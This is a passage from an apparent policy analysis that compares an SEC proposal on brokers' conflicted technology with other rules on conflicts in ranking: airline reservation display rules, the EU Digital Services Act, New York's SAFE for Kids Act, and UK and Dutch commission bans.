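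The airlines that owned the systems used the ranking to sell their own seats. Suppose a system scored each flight by how many minutes it left before or after the requested time, listed the lowest scores first, and added 60 to every rival's score. For a customer who wanted to leave at 9:00, the owner's 9:40 flight would score 40 and a rival's 9:10 flight would score 70, so the owner's flight would come first. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that preferential display was "the competitive raison d'être for having created the system in the first place."

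In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, banned this practice. Systems could no longer rank flights in their main displays by any factor directly or indirectly related to an airline's identity. They could still use departure time, travel time or the number of stops if they applied the same criteria to every airline. The board let the airlines keep their systems, so the rule limited how they could act on the conflict of interest but did not remove it.

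The rule, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), applied to firms that operated reservation systems for travel agents in the United States. A regulator had to prove only that an airline's identity had affected the order of the list, not that travelers had paid more or missed a better flight.

Compliance was fairly easy to check because systems had to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked. Rival airlines could also search on the same terminals and complain if their flights ranked too low. They had the expertise to spot bias and a strong financial reason to look for it, so regulators did not have to find it all themselves.

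Criteria that looked neutral caused more trouble. Some displays ranked connections on a single airline above those that required changing airlines. The preference applied to every airline alike, and many passengers shared it, but it favored large airlines with many connecting flights, including the systems' owners. The Department of Transportation had taken over the rules when the board closed at the end of 1984. Its *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) required each system to offer at least one display without this preference. The original ban already covered factors indirectly related to an airline's identity, but regulators did not deal with this preference until the new rule, 13 years later.

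The airlines that owned the systems kept some of their advantage after the ban. A 1988 study by the department found that travel agencies still booked a disproportionate share of flights on the airline that supplied their system, which the industry called the halo effect. Some of this was unrelated to the display, because agencies often chose the system of the airline that dominated their city and would have booked many of its flights anyway. This also makes it hard to tell how much the ban changed bookings.

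The rules required the Department of Transportation to review whether they were still needed, which it did in *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations; Statements of General Policy* (2002). By the end of that review, US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems and were selling many tickets on their own websites. The department reasoned that without airline owners, the systems' operators had less reason to favor any one airline. Its final rule, *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations*, ended most of the requirements immediately and kept the ban on display bias only until July 31, 2004.

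Independent systems had other reasons for bias. In January 2011 Sabre, by then independent, pushed American's flights down its displays during a contract dispute, until a Texas judge ordered it to stop. In 2016 the Department of Transportation issued a rule that prohibited airlines and ticket agents from biasing search results without disclosing it (Federal Register, 2016). The department's *Electronic Airline Information Systems* regulations include minimum disclosures for biased displays. US airline law therefore moved from banning a ranking factor to requiring disclosure, while the SEC wanted to move brokers and advisers in the opposite direction.

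### Recommender systems under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, covers recommender systems, the software that selects and ranks what people see on an online platform. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, including why some count for more than others. If a platform offers several versions of a recommender system, users must be able to switch between them easily. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version that does not use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict, for example, a person's interests or behavior.

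Article 38 restricts one input to a system but not what the system may optimize for. A platform could comply by offering a feed that ranks posts by how long the average user looks at them, which would still maximize engagement. A similar rule for brokers would not have affected Robinhood's list of top movers, which did not use personal data but still attracted buyers to the stocks on it.

Users can see a breach of these articles on their own phones. In 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram. Meta had refused the group's demands and talks had failed, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that both platforms returned users to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved between its sections. Anyone could have checked this by choosing the non-profiled feed, closing the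 app and opening it again. On October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court held that making users choose again each time caused "choice fatigue" and broke the law. It ordered Meta to remember each Dutch user's choice and to make the option easier to find.

The court gave Meta two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to a maximum of €5 million, which would be reached after 50 days. Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. After an appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, Meta made the changes on January 6, 2026, though about 4 percent of users had to wait until at least mid-March. In *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal doubled the maximum to €10 million because Meta could have reached the original limit too quickly for it to be much of an incentive.

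Meta no longer disputed the breach in that appeal, but said it would dispute it in separate proceedings, and has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. It is also unclear how much the option helps users. Fabbri asks whether people will use the extra control, and notes that in August 2025 the European Commission, the main enforcer of the DSA against the largest platforms, was looking for contractors to study how often they do.

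The European Commission has come closer to regulating objectives through a different part of the DSA, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their systems create. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) announced in July that Meta had done neither adequately. The Commission wanted Meta to make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented," among other changes. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) called the decision's legal basis contestable.

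In November the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* reported a similar preliminary finding about videos on subjects such as sadness and body image. The more a user interacts with such videos, the more of them the feed shows. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The officials want TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch a video.

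The Commission obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, and analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. An official said the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm." This supports the view that a regulator can judge a system by its outputs, but the Commission spent two and a half years building the tools to do so. The Commission must also show that TikTok's risk assessment and safeguards were inadequate, whereas the SEC would have had to show that a firm put its own interest ahead of its investors'. TikTok can still challenge the findings, and could be fined up to 6 percent of its global annual revenue if the Commission confirms them.

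The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, which would restrict a type of objective more directly. It would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Because of the word "solely", a platform could easily avoid the restriction by adding one other factor with a very small weight. The SEC's proposal avoided that problem by setting no minimum weight for a factor to be covered.

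### New York's limits on personalized feeds

New York enacted its SAFE for Kids Act in 2024. In the New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act* (2023), the legislature explained that platforms use personal data to predict what will keep each user engaged for as long as possible. But the act defines an "addictive feed" as any feed that selects or ranks users' posts based "in whole or in part" on information associated with the user or the user's device, whether or not it is designed to increase engagement. Under several exceptions, a platform can still show posts from accounts the user follows, answer a search, or respect the user's privacy settings.

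The law therefore restricts an input to the feed instead of the objective that worried the legislature. A feed that used a teenager's viewing history to show fewer upsetting videos would generally count as addictive, while a feed of the most-watched videos in the state would not, even if it kept teenagers on the app for longer. But the attorney general doesn't have to prove what a platform was trying to maximize. Investigators could set up two accounts that follow the same people but watch different videos, then check whether the platform ranks posts differently for them.

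A platform may not provide such a feed to a user in New York unless it has determined that the user is an adult or obtained a parent's consent. It also needs a parent's consent to notify a minor about the feed between midnight and 6 a.m. If a parent refuses, the platform must still let the minor use the service without the feed, according to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each violation.

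New York's SAFE for Kids Act applies only to platforms on which personalized feeds are a significant part of the service. The attorney general's final rules, released on July 28, 2026, set the threshold at 20 percent of the time that monthly active users spend on the platform, measured over any six-month period, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. If users spent an average of 50 minutes a day on an app, including 9 minutes on personalized feeds, the share would be 18 percent and the law would not apply. The SEC's proposal had no comparable threshold, so a firm would have had duties even if the only technology it used was a single spreadsheet formula.

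Much of the detail in the rules concerns checking users' ages. An accredited third party must test each method every year. ZwillGen reports that a method may wrongly classify no more than 1 percent of children aged 8 to 13 as adults, but up to 15 percent of 17-year-olds. A compliant platform could therefore still give some minors the restricted feed. New York thus set a numerical standard of the kind the SEC had declined to set for its own tests.

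The rules take effect on January 25, 2027, so nobody yet knows whether they will change how much time minors spend online or how minors feel. A court may also block them before then. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued in federal court in Manhattan on November 23, 2026. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) reports the group's argument that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and burdening the privacy of adults who want personalized feeds. NetChoice also notes in *New York’s Final SAFE for Kids Rules Cement an Unconstitutional Censorship Regime* that courts have overturned similar laws in other states.

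The result is hard to predict. In 2024 the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to display as protected speech, but left open how this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior. The following year, a federal appeals court in California refused to block most of that state's law on addictive feeds. That decision does not bind courts in New York. If the SEC had adopted its rule, a broker could have argued that its alerts were also protected speech, though courts give commercial speech less protection.

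### Bans on commissions for investment advice

The UK and the Netherlands tried to prevent a conflict of interest, for both advisers and programs, by banning commissions. Fund companies and insurers used to pay UK advisers a commission for selling their products. Since December 31, 2012, UK firms have had to charge the client for advice on retail investments instead, and cannot accept commissions from product providers for new recommendations. The Netherlands banned such payments to investment firms in 2014. Its ban also covers retail customers who trade without advice, while the UK's applies only when a firm makes a personal recommendation.

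Because the ban applies to payments, a regulator mainly has to show that a provider paid a firm for a recommendation. Contracts and accounts can prove that without evidence about the adviser's motives or software. If a robo-adviser's formula gives points for revenue, the ban reduces the revenue term for outside funds to zero without any change to the code, because those funds can no longer pay the firm. The firm's own funds can still earn points for revenue, because the firm can still collect their management fees.

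The consultancy Europe Economics evaluated the UK reforms for the FCA in 2014. It found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, while products that had paid little or none, such as index-tracking funds, became more popular. This is some of the best evidence that removing an incentive changes what firms recommend. But the reforms also required advisers to be better qualified, and low-cost funds were becoming more popular in other countries too, so the ban on commissions may not explain the whole change.

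Clients with little money may have lost access to advice. The UK Treasury and FCA's 2016 *Financial Advice Market Review* reported that customers bought about two-thirds of retail investment products without advice in 2014–15, up from about 40 percent in 2011–12. The share of advice firms that asked for a portfolio of more than £100,000 rose from 13 percent in 2013 to 32 percent in 2015. Some customers may have stopped paying commissions for advice they had never wanted. Others probably needed help and could no longer afford it. Critics of the SEC's proposal predicted the same harm if firms gave up automated tools.

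The ban also left other conflicts in place. Advisers could still charge a percentage of a client's assets. Some UK advisers charged for pension advice only if the client transferred the pension, which gave them a reason to recommend a transfer even though no provider paid a commission. In 2020 the FCA banned most of these arrangements for transfers out of pensions that guarantee an income.

For trading apps, the closest equivalent is a ban on payment for order flow. The UK's regulator has treated these payments as generally incompatible with a broker's duties since 2012, and the EU banned them in 2024, with national exemptions due to end by June 30, 2026. The UK's experience suggests that a ban alone would not stop brokers from encouraging trades. In the FCA's 2025 study of trading apps, some UK apps still had five or more engagement features. Without payment for order flow, brokers can earn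 more from active customers through currency conversion fees, price spreads and leveraged products.

### How the laws compare with the SEC's proposal

The table separates the two main ways in which the DSA deals with recommender systems, because they require different evidence.

| Law | What it restricts | When it applies | What a regulator has to show | Results by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
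| SEC proposal | Any firm interest that software puts ahead of an investor's | A firm uses covered technology in an investor interaction | The firm's interest came first and the firm did not fix it, or the firm skipped required tests, policies or records | None, because the SEC never adopted it |
| US airline display rule, 1984–2004 | A ranking factor: the airline's identity | A system displays flights to travel agents | Identity affected the ranking, directly or through a proxy | Ended open preference for owners' flights, but a halo effect remained |
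| DSA, Articles 27 and 38 | An input: personal data used for profiling, in at least one version of the feed | A platform has at least 45 million monthly EU users (Article 27 also covers smaller platforms) | The option or explanation is missing, or the option is hard to find or keep | Meta changed its apps for Dutch users; the effect on them is unknown |
| DSA, risk duties | Design, including what the recommender system optimizes | A platform has at least 45 million monthly EU users | The platform's risk assessment or safeguards were inadequate | Preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok |
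| SAFE for Kids Act | An input: information about the user or device | A platform provides a personalized feed without confirming that the user is an adult or obtaining a parent's consent | The feed used such information, no exception applied, and feeds took up at least 20 percent of users' time | Not yet in force, and under challenge in court |
| UK commission ban | A payment from a product provider | A firm recommends a retail investment product to a retail client | The provider paid the firm for the recommendation | Fewer sales of products that had paid high commissions, but less advice for small accounts |

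The airline rule is the closest precedent for removing a firm's interest from a ranking, but conditions were unusually favorable. Regulators knew which factor to look for, the formulas were short, and rival airlines could see the same lists as everyone else. A broker's competitors cannot see the alerts it sends to its customers, and a customer cannot tell what an alert would have been without the broker's interest. Flights can also be sorted by neutral criteria, such as departure time, while a system built to maximize trades has no comparable neutral criteria.

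Articles 27 and 38 of the DSA let users keep the profiled feed, so they are much closer to informed consent than to the SEC's proposed duty to eliminate or neutralize a conflict. The DSA's risk duties are a better match because they can force a platform to change its recommender system even if users like it. But they apply to a small number of very large companies that the European Commission can investigate one at a time, while the SEC's rule would have applied to thousands of brokers and advisers, many of them small.

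New York's law is a poor model for investment advice, partly because it protects children and lets parents decide, while most investors are adults who can make their own decisions. It also restricts personalization, which investment advice requires. An adviser can't give suitable advice without considering a client's age, savings and tolerance for risk.

The commission ban works only where a regulator can identify a payment and prohibit it without closing the business. The ban would not have stopped Schwab from earning interest on clients' cash, because no fund company paid Schwab a commission to hold the cash. A regulator also cannot ban every form of revenue that rises when customers trade, unless it is willing to make brokers charge a flat fee.
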